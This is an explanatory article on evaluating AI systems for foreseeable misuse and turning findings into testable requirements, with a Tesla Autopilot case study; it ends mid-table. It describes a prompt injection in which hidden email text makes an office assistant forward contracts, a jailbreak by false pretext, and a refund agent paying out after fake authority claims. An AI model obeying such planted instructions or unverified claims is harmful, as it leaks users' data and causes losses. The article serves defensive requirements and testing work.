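# Evaluating AI Systems for Foreseeable Misuse and Turning Misuse Findings into Requirements

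## Intended use, foreseeable misuse and what an evaluation of them involves

Evaluating an AI system for foreseeable misuse means finding out how it behaves when people use it in ways its developer did not intend but could have predicted. It complements ordinary testing, which checks that the system does its job. Developers look for misuse before release by imagining and staging it, and after release by watching what users do. A fault fixed in one version can return in the next, so much of the practice is turning findings into requirements, each with a test that later versions must pass. Standards bodies developed the idea for consumer goods, machinery and medical devices before it was applied to AI. The European Union adopted much of their vocabulary in its 2024 AI Act.

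### The two definitions

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's definitions. A provider places an AI system on the market, or puts it into service, under its own name, and a deployer uses the system professionally. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of that use. Because sales material counts, a company that sells a chatbot as a homework helper would struggle to argue later that it never meant children to use it.

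Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose which may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The definition does not mention motive. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard (prEN 18228), repeats the definition and adds two notes, which say that the behaviour covers all types of relevant users and that the misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". The second note is useful because many people take "misuse" to imply bad intentions, as the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, points out. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and its wording may still change.

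The Johner Institute says a manufacturer should expect a patient to share a single-use lancet with relatives, but need not expect a surgeon to use a disposable general-surgery scalpel for experimental operations on the brain or nerves. The institute also holds that an action becomes reasonably foreseeable after it has happened once, which is stricter than anything in the definitions. By that standard, the first report of such an operation would make the scalpel misuse foreseeable too. What counts as foreseeable grows with experience, and a provider cannot call a misuse unforeseeable merely because it failed to think of it.

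### Where the idea comes from

The term was already in use in ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), the first edition of Guide 51, which two international standards organisations wrote for people who draft safety standards. Its definition covered unintended use that people's ordinary behaviour could bring about, whether alone or together with a product design that encouraged it. The reference to design was gone by 1999. Electropedia's *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013), an entry in an online dictionary of technical terms, keeps the 1999 wording, which refers only to "readily predictable human behaviour". The European Commission's page for *Recital 65*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, has the same phrase. The note about intention came through ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk management standard ISO 14971, which has the same wording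 as the AI draft. The AI Act itself added the interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

Under the 1990 wording, the product was partly the cause of misuse, and the rules on remedies still reflect that idea. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), the third edition of Guide 51, ranks protective measures in a fixed order: safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user, which may never replace the other two. A worked example in ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), the guidance that accompanies ISO 14971, shows why information ranks last. A manufacturer designs a device for single use and warns against reusing it. Usability tests show that people understand the warning and the danger, but that some are likely to reuse the device anyway. The manufacturer must then assess the risk of reuse like any other risk, and may need a control that does not depend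 on anyone reading a label. By the same reasoning, a clause in an AI provider's terms of use is the weakest protection available.

### One product, four kinds of use

An AI assistant for office work might read an employee's documents and mail, draft text and send messages. An employee uses it correctly by asking it to summarise a long report and checking the summary before relying on it.

Mistaken use involves no ill will. The employee copies a figure from the summary into a contract without checking it, or starts sorting job applications with the assistant, unaware that the provider forbids it. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* discusses a hypothetical case of the second kind, in which staff break company policy by screening CVs with Microsoft's Copilot. This change of purpose could make the employer itself the provider of a high-risk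 system under the Act.

Misuse is deliberate abuse when the user wants a forbidden result. For example, an employee asks for an email that impersonates a bank, is refused, and asks again, falsely claiming that the email is for a fraud-awareness course. If the model then writes the email, the second request is a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse.

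In an attack by an outsider, the employee does nothing wrong. A stranger sends the employee a message containing hidden text that tells the assistant to forward recent contracts to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the hidden text and forwards the contracts. The legal definition fits this case poorly because the stranger is hardly a user of the product, but an evaluation that excluded it for that reason would miss a serious fault. This case also needs a different remedy. A clearer screen may help an employee who makes a mistake, but it won't stop an abuser, who will ignore it, or an outsider, who will never see it.

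### The steps of an evaluation

The 2014 edition of ISO/IEC's guide gives a procedure that runs from identifying users to reducing risk until it is tolerable. The CEN-CENELEC draft keeps that outline and adds testing and work after release, and Article 9 of the AI Act makes a process of this kind compulsory for high-risk systems. In practice the work goes roughly as follows:

1. State the intended purpose, including who should use the system and under what conditions.
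2. List the likely users, the other people whom the system may affect, and the misuses that predictable behaviour could produce.
3. Estimate for each misuse how probable the harm is and how severe it would be.
4. Test whether the system permits the misuse, and how often.
5. Add safeguards, which are measures that prevent, detect or correct misuse: refusal training, a filter, account monitoring.
6. Retest, to see whether the safeguards work and whether they have caused new faults.
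7. Judge the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.
8. Monitor the system after release. The Act's term for this is post-market monitoring, the provider's collection and review of experience with the system, and its results lead back to the second step.

Step seven requires criteria for acceptable risk. The CEN-CENELEC draft obliges providers to set objective criteria themselves but does not specify acceptable levels. ISO's guidance for medical devices recommends fixing the criteria before the assessment starts, because the results could otherwise influence them. A provider that decides a 5% attack success rate is tolerable only after learning that 4% of attacks on its assistant succeed has not judged whether the risk is acceptable.

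Step three is harder for misuse than for mechanical failure. Under ISO's guidance, the probability of a hazardous situation is the product of the probabilities of the independent events that lead to it, such as a cracked wire and a user opening the cover. If refusal training and an output filter would each stop nine abusive requests in ten, and their failures are independent, then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one request in a hundred, gets through. If the same disguises defeat both, one in ten gets through. Abusers look for such disguises, so independence is an especially unsafe assumption for deliberate misuse. Abusers can also try repeatedly, and an attack that works once in a hundred attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of working at least once in a hundred independent tries. Where nobody can estimate a probability, ISO's guidance allows a manufacturer to base its criteria on severity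 alone, which is often more honest for deliberate misuse.

### Capabilities, safeguards and users

"Testing for misuse" can refer to three different activities. One is finding out what a system can do. Evaluators might switch off the office assistant's safeguards and ask it for fraudulent emails, to learn whether the emails would deceive anyone. If they would not, a failure of the safeguards would do little harm, at least until a more capable version is released.

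Testers check separately whether the safeguards hold, usually by red teaming, which means having people or programs attack the system to find its faults. They can store the attempts in an attack corpus, a collection of recorded or constructed attempts to make a system do what it should not, and rerun them later. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that obtain the forbidden result. This rate is misleading on its own because an assistant that refuses everything gets a perfect score of zero, so testers also count false refusals, which are refusals of legitimate requests.

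Neither activity reveals how people actually use the product. To learn that, researchers watch volunteers work with it before release and study real use afterwards. An employee who pastes an unchecked figure into a contract will show up in these studies but not in a collection of attacks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that current practice concentrates on faults in the model and neglects the system around it, including users who come to rely on it too much. The argument draws on experience in cybersecurity, not on measurements of how red teams spend their time, but the office assistant example supports it. The hidden line in the email is dangerous because the assistant can read mail and send files, and a tester who only chatted with the underlying model would miss that danger.

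### From an observed misuse to checked evidence

Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each problem that red teaming finds, rank it by risk, fix it, and verify that the fix has not caused another. Without this follow-up, they write, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise". The email attack can illustrate the five steps from a finding to a lasting protection.

The observed misuse is one message that made the assistant forward contracts. Blocking that message would be nearly useless, since the attacker can reword it. The developer therefore looks for the general pattern, which is that the assistant obeys instructions in material it was only supposed to read. A misuse case records this pattern as a short description of a hostile or mistaken use, from which engineers can derive requirements. One requirement might be that the assistant never sends a file outside the company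 unless the user confirms it.

The requirement then needs a test with a threshold. The developer might write 500 messages with hidden instructions, varied in wording and format, and require that none of them causes the assistant to send a file without confirmation. A second set of 500 ordinary requests to send files would test whether the assistant still sends files when it should, with a limit of, say, 2% false refusals. These numbers are invented, and choosing real ones is a judgement about acceptable risk. If the requirement, with its test and threshold, applies to every later version, it is a standing requirement. Each repetition of the test on a new version is a regression test, which checks that the earlier fault has not come back. The 1990 edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51 already told standards writers always to consider requirements, tests and compliance criteria together.

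The last link is evidence for someone to check, namely which version the developer tested, with which inputs and what result. For medical devices, ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to be able to trace every identified hazard to its analysis, its control, the verification of that control and the remaining risk. The second link, the pattern, is usually the weakest. A pattern that is too narrow lets the next variant through, and one that is too broad blocks honest work. Later testing can't correct either mistake, because the tests are based on the same pattern.

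### Conformity assessment and assurance

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". In the AI Act, these are the requirements for high-risk systems. An assessment is first-party if the provider carries it out, second-party if an organisation with an interest as a user does, and third-party if the organisation is independent of the provider and has no such interest. An assessment by a consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control is still first-party, even if the provider calls it an external review. A notified body is an independent organisation that a state designates to carry out conformity assessments. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested. Once the Official Journal publishes its reference, a provider that follows the standard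 is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. CEN-CENELEC wrote its risk management draft in response to such a request.

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system has a stated property. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025) distinguishes confidence that the finished system meets its specification from confidence that the specification meets real needs. Conformity assessment deals with the first and takes the requirements as given. If nobody wrote a requirement about hidden instructions in email, the office assistant can pass every required test and still hand over the contracts. Someone who seeks assurance that the assistant is safe to use with confidential mail therefore has to ask whether the requirements are complete. They can set out the answer in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is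 safe enough for a stated use and setting.

The two overlap, since a successful conformity assessment gives grounds for confidence. Both also depend on who does the checking and what they are allowed to see. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, only a small share of which were independent third parties. Those firms reported that clients often withhold information they need, sometimes for commercial reasons or for fear of exposing their systems to attack.

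## Misuse cases: writing an attack down as a requirement

Software engineers often plan a system by writing use cases, each of which describes one complete interaction that gives somebody something of value, such as withdrawing cash from a machine. The method works well for functions that customers ask for, but less well for security, because customers seldom ask for security functions and mostly worry about things that should not happen. Around 2000, a few researchers began adapting use cases to describe interactions that do damage.

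### Abuse cases and misuse cases

*Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* (McDermott and Fox, 1999) defines an abuse case as a complete interaction between a system and one or more actors that harms the system, one of the actors or someone else with a stake in the system. The description must include the harm itself. For example, an intruder who obtains a secret encryption key completes an abuse case only after doing something harmful with it, such as posting it on a public website. This requirement keeps the analysis focused on losses that a customer would recognise.

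An abuse case also describes the attacker's resources, skills and objectives. McDermott and Fox used the example of a teaching laboratory that students reached over the internet, and described two kinds of outside attacker. A "Script Kiddie" works alone with other people's tools for about 24 hours on a target. A "Nazgul" has an organisation's budget and superior technical skills, and may work on a target for 90 days. A 40-bit encryption key might be enough against a Script Kiddie but not against a Nazgul. McDermott and Fox wanted the test team to have the same skills and resources as the attacker in the abuse case. By that standard, a few hours of manual prompting is poor evidence of whether a chatbot can resist an attacker who can run an automated search for a month.

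In *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, Sindre and Opdahl used the term misuse case for a function the system should not allow, and designed a form for describing one. The form has fields for the steps that lead to the misuser's success, the likely misuser, the people who could be harmed, the worst outcome, and the outcome that prevention or detection should guarantee. Most fields can stay empty at first.

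Sindre and Opdahl drew a rough line between requirements and design. A requirement identifies a misuse the customer does not want to happen, and design covers how to prevent it. An engineer who starts by writing "add a password" has skipped the requirement and may never consider other remedies that could work better, such as dropping a function that is only a minor convenience but makes a dangerous misuse possible.

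The written misuse case also records why a team chose a defence. A chatbot team, for example, might choose a cheap, weak defence because an attack seems unlikely, and then someone publishes instructions for the attack. The team can raise its estimate of the risk and follow the links from the misuse case to every part of the design that needs review.

### The car thief's next move

The best-known example comes from *Misuse Cases* (Alexander, 2003), a short article for practising engineers. Its diagram shows a driver and the uses of a car on the left, and a thief and the misuses on the right. The driver wants to drive the car. The thief's misuse case, "Steal the car", threatens that use, so the designer adds a function, "Lock the car", to mitigate the threat. The thief then breaks the door lock and shorts the ignition to start the engine without a key. In response, the designer adds "Lock the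 transmission", so that the thief can't drive away even with the engine running.

Alexander compares this to chess or Go, where a good player looks for the opponent's best move and blocks it. An analyst who considered only the driver's wishes would not have asked for a transmission lock. New components can bring new threats, so the analysis has to continue as the design becomes more detailed.

It stops when another defence is no longer worth its cost, given the size and probability of the threat and the chance that the defence will defeat it. Suppose thieves who short the ignition take one car in a hundred over its lifetime, at a loss of $20,000 each. The expected loss is $200 per car. A transmission lock that stops half of these thefts saves $100 per car, so it is worth fitting at $40 but not at $150. The lock doesn't have to stop every thief. Alexander writes that neutralising all possible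 threats is "wishful thinking and can't be stated as a requirement".

Defences can also hurt lawful users. In Alexander's second security example, strict controls on a web portal frustrate these users and drive them to other services, but loosening the controls invites intruders. An AI provider faces the same trade-off when it weighs attack success against false refusals. Alexander advises keeping the misuse cases after the design is finished, partly as candidate tests and partly because a team that discards them may repeat the same argument at the next upgrade.

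### Honest users and poor design

Alexander suggested that the method could also cover usability, with a novice confused by the interface treated as the hostile agent. Faily and Fléchais (2014), in *Finding and resolving security misusability with misusability cases*, objected that this casts the user as an attacker and blames people for poor design. They proposed the misusability case, a scenario in which someone inadvertently exploits a weakness in the system while achieving an ordinary goal.

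The main example comes from a web portal for sharing data from medical studies. Brian, a fictional but typical data manager, has to upload descriptions of several datasets, some public and some sensitive. He finds no useful instructions, so he works out the format from scripts he downloads. To save time, he bases most of his files on one template. One of these files labels sensitive material as public. The portal accepts it and reports a successful upload, and Brian doesn't know anything is wrong.

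Faily and Fléchais traced the accident to missing documentation and a missing check. They added requirements to publish the expected format with the import tool and to compare each upload with the study's policy on what it may release. Documentation of good practice was outside the scope of their analysis, so they assigned that problem to the portal's administrators. They argue that a problem without a named owner tends to stay unsolved because everyone assumes it belongs to someone else.

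The analysis found 21 obstacles to the portal's security and usability goals, 15 of them through misusability cases. The whole exercise produced 22 security requirements, compared with 11 in the original specification. These counts show that the method can produce obstacles and requirements, but not that the portal became safer, because the developers were free to ignore the new requirements. One of the two researchers also did the analysis, and the portal's developers stood in for real users.

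### A refund agent, from incidents to a standing requirement

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent built on a language model. The agent can look up orders and issue refunds. Customers may have a refund within 30 days of delivery, and anything later needs a supervisor's approval. In one month, staff find five late refunds with no approval on record:

- One customer wrote that she was the shop's regional manager and was authorising the refund herself.
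- Another said that someone on the phone team had approved it the day before.
- A third pasted in a notice, laid out like an internal message, which announced that the 30-day limit was suspended.
- A fourth claimed to be testing the agent for the company that built it.
- The last gave a false delivery date.

Four of the five conversations belong together because in each the agent treated a claim of authority as proof of it. The false delivery date is a separate problem, since the agent could have checked it against the courier's records. Sorting the incidents by wording would have hidden what the four share, because the pasted notice is worded nothing like the regional manager's message.

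Without the attack's exact wording, the misuse case is that a person claims an authority the agent cannot verify from the conversation, and the agent pays a refund it would otherwise have declined. The description ends in a loss, as McDermott and Fox's definition requires. If the agent calls the customer "manager" but pays nothing, the misuse has not succeeded.

The shop writes this requirement: "The agent must not issue a refund outside the refund policy unless a supervisor has approved that refund in the staff system." This leaves the design open, as Sindre and Opdahl recommend. Engineers could train the model to be more suspicious or make the payment software reject any late refund that lacks an approval record. The payment check is a much stronger defence because a customer who persuades the model still gets no money.

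Testers connect a copy of the agent to a dummy payment system and run 400 conversations containing false claims of authority. They vary the language, length and kind of claim, including some kinds no customer has tried. A failure is a late refund in the payment log without a matching approval, so nobody has to judge the agent's tone. The threshold is zero failures, although the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.7% even if all 400 attempts pass. With a payment check in place, even one failure points to a bug. If the model's training were the only defence, zero failures might be unachievable, and the shop would have to decide before the test how much it could afford to lose.

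Another 300 conversations contain legitimate refund requests, including late ones with a genuine approval and ones from customers who happen to mention that they manage a restaurant. The agent must pay at least 297 of them.

The head of refunds owns the requirement, because they can change the policy and have to cover the losses. The engineers run the tests, but the owner receives each new incident, decides whether it fits the pattern and has it added to the attack corpus.

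The shop repeats the test whenever it changes the model, the agent's instructions or the agent's tools. The owner may retire the requirement if the agent can no longer issue refunds, or if a broader requirement covers the same payments and includes its tests. A year without failures is not a reason to retire it, because a working safeguard would produce that result.

As with the car thief, blocking one attack will lead to another. A customer stopped by the payment check may ring the shop and talk a junior supervisor into entering an approval. That misuse needs its own case, and no change to the model will fix it. The shop should also find out whether any of the claims were true. If someone on the phone team promised a refund with a supervisor's agreement but had no way to record the approval, the customer was honest and the incident is a misusability case. The remedy is to give the phone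 team a better screen for recording approvals.

### Why nobody can test "resist manipulation"

The shop might instead have written "The system shall resist manipulation." That requirement would allow one tester to fail the agent for addressing a customer as "manager" and another to pass it because most of the attempts failed.

To be testable, a misuse requirement needs a forbidden result that a tester can observe, a description of who is trying to obtain it and how, a set of attempts, and a threshold fixed in advance. It also needs a limit on the harm to legitimate use. The requirement should also name an owner, so that someone has to act on a failure, and a condition for retirement, so that people are less likely to drop the test when it becomes inconvenient.

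Vague requirements are common in published work. Dashti and Radomirović (2018), in *An Anti-Pattern for Misuse Cases*, collected examples from the research literature, including the threat "theft from internal IT" with the remedy "secure internal IT system". They call these orphan misuse cases because they are not connected to any particular function of the system. In their view, the analysis stops before answering the difficult questions, such as what the attacker can do, what the asset is worth and what protection would cost.

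*Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, reviews 45 sources and identifies 13 classes of attack with 24 variants. It links each threat to the part of the system it endangers and to a security requirement. The requirement for jailbreaks is "Resist jailbreak attack", and the others have the same form. They are useful as labels that lead an engineer from a threat to a list of possible countermeasures, but the engineer cannot use them to determine whether a system is good enough.

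Karagjaur's own experiment illustrates the difficulty. It tested Mistral Small 3.1, an open-weight model, with 100 prompts from a public collection of jailbreaks. Of the applicable prompts, 78% produced harmful output without the developer's official safety measure and 70% did with it. Karagjaur judges the measure a partial but insufficient mitigation, though "Resist jailbreak attack" doesn't specify what rate would be low enough.

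### Misuse cases written by language models

Writing misuse cases takes time and requires thinking like an attacker, and many development teams have no security specialist. In *Generating Abuse Stories and Misuse Cases using Large Language Models*, Cheh, Shing and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could write first drafts. They gave five models two kinds of design document, use case scenarios and user stories (brief statements of what a user wants from the software). Following strict instructions, the models produced misuse case scenarios and abuse stories, the hostile counterpart of user stories. The output was large and covered diverse attacks, but it needed "extensive postprocessing" before it was useful. The researchers concluded that the models complement developers' efforts and give non-specialists a place to start.

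A related project offers firmer evidence because it ran its misuse scenarios. Cheh, Tay and Chen generated the scenarios automatically from use cases and executed them with test code that developers had already written for the ordinary functions. They found seven flaws in two widely used open-source applications. Developers had fixed several of these only after someone found them by chance, and the rest were new.

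Newer models still have trouble writing testable requirements. In *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges*, Takaronis, Kollarou and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for the security requirements of a cyber range, a simulated environment for security training. The models wrote 84 requirements, which the researchers merged into 27. Five experts rated each one, and judged the requirements necessary in 98.5% of ratings and clear in 87.4%, but testable in only 44.4%. One requirement, for example, calls for alerts about "suspicious or policy-violating behaviour", but a tester would first have to know what counts as suspicious.

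Some of the detail that a tester needs may have been lost during the merging rather than omitted by the models. Each model had to propose a way to verify every requirement, and the researchers then replaced specific methods, such as protocol analysis, with broad ones, such as a review of the configuration.

### The attack that nobody listed

Defenders of the method agree with the obvious objection to it, that no list of misuses is ever complete. Dashti and Radomirović point out that grandmasters still occasionally find chess attacks that thousands of players missed for centuries, and that industrial computer systems are far more complex than chess.

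Dashti and Radomirović propose going through the system's functions and asking how someone could misuse each one, instead of trying to list attacks. In one example, a political party's website refuses to register the same email address twice, so anybody can type in a public figure's address and learn from the error message whether that person has an account. A close look at the registration function reveals this problem, which a list of well-known attacks would probably not suggest. The method doesn't cover common programming flaws, which they leave to code inspection and testing. Their evidence that the approach works better is thin. They report that their students stopped reciting the names of attacks and began to think about the system, and they leave an industrial study to future work.

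A requirement that forbids a result can also make up for some gaps in the list. The shop's requirement forbids an unapproved late refund whatever the customer says to get it, so it covers tricks that nobody has thought of. It would not prevent a different kind of harm that nobody had foreseen, such as the agent revealing one customer's address to another.

Using several models can reveal more of these harms. In the cyber range study, nine of the 27 requirements each came from only one model, so a team that used a single model would have missed some. In *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation*, Perez-Acuna, Martín and Yelmo (2026) pooled the requirements from 24 runs in which older models had turned ten general security controls into requirements for a specific system. The pool contained all 72 requirements on the experts' reference list, while single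 configurations found fewer than half on average. It also contained 111 invalid requirements. To reduce the reviewers' work, Perez-Acuna and colleagues ranked the candidates by how many runs had proposed them, which put valid requirements well ahead of invalid ones overall. This ranking is risky for misuse cases because an unusual attack that only one run proposed will rank near the bottom, among the invalid ones.

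People can also discard a good idea because it does not fit their plan. In the cyber range study, one model generated a requirement to keep the platform available. Takaronis and colleagues removed it because none of the security objectives they had written beforehand mentioned availability.

McDermott and Fox deliberately left their models incomplete so that customers could understand them, and considered the models unfit for systems that need high assurance. McDermott (2001), in *Abuse-Case-Based Assurance Arguments*, later extended the method to produce an explicit argument that a system is secure, again for projects without security experts. He concedes that the method, used this way, gives less assurance than traditional methods, though arguably more than considering security case by case.

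## Tesla Autopilot: misuse by inattentive drivers

People can misuse a system without malicious intent. A driver who stops watching the road while Tesla's Autopilot steers is not seeking a forbidden result and may not notice that their attention has drifted. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, investigated such crashes between 2021 and 2024, and Tesla recalled about two million cars. NHTSA then opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

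### What the car did and how it checked the driver

Autopilot combines two functions. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle in front. Autosteer detects lane markings and nearby vehicles and keeps the car in its lane. Tesla classes the combination as Level 2 on SAE International's driving automation scale, meaning the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it constantly.

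Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that the driver must keep their hands on the wheel at all times, watch the surroundings and intervene when necessary. It also states that, unless Autosteer is working with a separate function for city streets, it is meant for controlled-access highways, which have no crossings or traffic lights. Reading messages while using Autopilot and switching it on along an ordinary road with junctions are therefore both misuses.

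The car checked attention mainly by detecting hands on the steering wheel, and it gave visual and audible alerts if it detected none. Some drivers found this check easy to fool, AgriNews (2023) reported. In older cars, according to InsideEVs, they could jam an orange or a ball into the wheel, and the car registered the pressure as a hand. Later cars also had a camera above the rear-view mirror, which Tesla says can detect inattention. Drivers can also pass the steering-wheel check without trying to fool it, by resting a hand on the wheel while reading a phone.

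### What investigators found in 956 crashes

NHTSA examined Autopilot after a May 2016 crash in which a Model S in Autopilot mode hit a tractor-trailer crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The agency closed that case without identifying a defect trend, but said it had not ruled out a defect. In August 2021 it opened a new investigation into eleven incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, a required step before it could demand a recall.

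Early evidence already cast doubt on Autopilot's alerts. According to Claims Journal's *US Agency Seeks Updated Responses from Tesla in Autopilot Probe* (2023), nine of eleven cars in earlier crashes recorded no driver engagement and no alert until the last minute before the collision. Four gave no alert at all during their final period of Autopilot use.

Before closing the case on 25 April 2024, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. According to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators studied 446 crashes from early 2018 to August 2022 in detail, using event data recorders, logs and video from the cars' cameras. The other 510, from the following year, came from reports that manufacturers must file under a standing federal order. Investigators relied mainly on Tesla's own accounts of these crashes, with video and logs for some. Where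 video and logs were missing, they recorded how confident they were in their assessment.

They set aside 489 crashes. In 165 of these another vehicle was at fault, 131 had too little information, and 81 were unrelated or had happened without Autopilot fully engaged. Another 75 involved a test version of Full Self-Driving, a separate Tesla product, and 37 fell under "other". The remaining 467 formed three groups:

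- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path.
- In 145, the car lost its grip, typically on a wet road, and left its lane.
- In 111, the driver appeared to have cancelled Autosteer by moving the wheel, without realising it. Cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered.

All 13 fatal crashes among the 467 were in the frontal group, and they killed 14 people. In its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA wrote that foreseeable driver misuse had played "an apparent role" in "at least 13" fatal crashes, which is a weaker claim than saying misuse caused them. The "at least" is justified because there was too little information to judge four other fatal crashes.

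The strongest evidence of inattention is how long hazards were visible and how late drivers reacted. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In 59 it was visible for five seconds or more, and in 19 of those for more than ten. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 145 metres in five seconds. Drivers' reactions were identifiable in 135 incidents. In 82% of these the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all.

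These percentages cover only crashes. A driver who looks up and brakes in time is not counted, so the data cannot show how many Autopilot users were inattentive. NHTSA also did not establish how often cars crash with Autopilot engaged. Tesla's automatic crash reports come mostly from crashes in which an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record.

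NHTSA found that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's own criteria for engagement. The check was working as designed, but it passed drivers who were not watching the road. This is the most important finding for anyone writing requirements, and it does not depend on crash rates.

### Whether the driver or the design was to blame

Tesla has repeatedly said that Autopilot does not make a car self-driving and is for a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel (Insurance Journal, 2024). On this view, a driver who looks at a phone has ignored a clear instruction and is responsible for the consequences. This argument has some merit because the driver agreed to supervise, the car displayed reminders, and in most of the frontal crashes that NHTSA timed, a driver looking ahead would have had several seconds to act.

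NHTSA agreed that inattentive drivers had crashed, but argued that the design had encouraged them to stop paying attention. It compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining a weak check on the driver with a system that was easy to engage and did a great deal by itself. Autopilot also resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering, and switched Autosteer off if the driver persisted. The rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane-centring by themselves. Tesla drivers who steered had to reactivate Autosteer, which slightly penalized them for being involved.

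The name "Autopilot" also drew criticism. NHTSA observed that competitors preferred words such as "assist" or "team", whereas "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control. A letter from Senator Markey's office cites a California judge's December 2025 decision that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively. A manual is poor evidence of how people will use a system if sales material encourages them to rely on the system more than the manual allows.

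A Florida jury weighed both positions in Benavides v. Tesla. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Besides being distracted, McGee was using Autopilot on a road Tesla had not intended it for.

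Fortune (2025) reported that McGee admitted he had been wrong to let his phone distract him, and that he settled separately with Angulo and the Benavides family. Tesla denied that its technology had anything to do with the crash. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

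Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. Its brief opposes a legal duty to adopt car features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation, which also supports Tesla, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, since the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive award.

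The appeal may change the sum or remove Tesla's liability, but the jury's division of blame shows why "the driver was responsible" is not a sufficient answer for an evaluator. Unlike a court, which divides responsibility for one crash after it has happened, an evaluator asks beforehand whether people will predictably behave this way and whether a different design would lead fewer of them to do so. The answer to both questions can be yes even if the driver is mostly at fault.

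### How ISO 21448 treats the inattentive driver

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a failed sensor. If Autopilot holds its lane but drives into a parked fire engine, it may not have malfunctioned, because its designers never made it able to recognise every stationary object. The danger comes from that limit combined with a driver who is too inattentive to compensate for it.

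The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which can contribute to harm directly or indirectly. Direct misuse helps trigger the hazardous behaviour, for example when a driver turns on a highway feature on a street with junctions. Indirect misuse doesn't change the car's behaviour but makes the outcome harder to control, for example when the driver is reading a phone as the car approaches a fire engine. A manufacturer that follows the standard looks for both kinds, considers whether the design can prevent or detect and mitigate them, tests the result, and keeps collecting evidence after the car goes on sale.

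ISO 21448 classes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use as "feature abuse" and excludes them. Wedging an orange in the steering wheel probably counts as feature abuse. The exclusion makes the standard narrower than the EU AI Act, whose definition of foreseeable misuse does not depend on motive. The boundary is also awkward for a designer, because the driver with the orange and the driver with one idle hand on the wheel both get past the same sensor. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes could catch both.

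NHTSA based its case on US safety-defect law, and its closing documents do not cite ISO 21448. But the agency arrived at a similar principle, that the controls on a driver have to be strong enough for the system they accompany. A weak check might be adequate for a car that the driver must steer frequently, because steering keeps the driver involved.

### Recall 23V-838: five changes to the software

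Tesla filed the recall of 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023 and sent the remedy over the air. The company stated that the controls on Autosteer "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It also wrote that it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was acting "in the interest of resolving" the investigation. NHTSA later claimed that its analysis aligned with Tesla's conclusion, but the two agreed on little beyond Tesla's statement about the controls.

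The remedy had five parts, which the regulator described in a letter to the company, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

| Problem | Tesla's change | What kind of change it is |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers do not realise that Autosteer is off | An optional setting makes a steering override cancel cruise control as well, so that the car slows noticeably | A change in how the car behaves, off by default on cars already sold |
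| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention requirements near traffic controls | More checking; Autopilot still works on these roads |
| Drivers disengage as soon as Autopilot starts | More monitoring just after activation | More checking |
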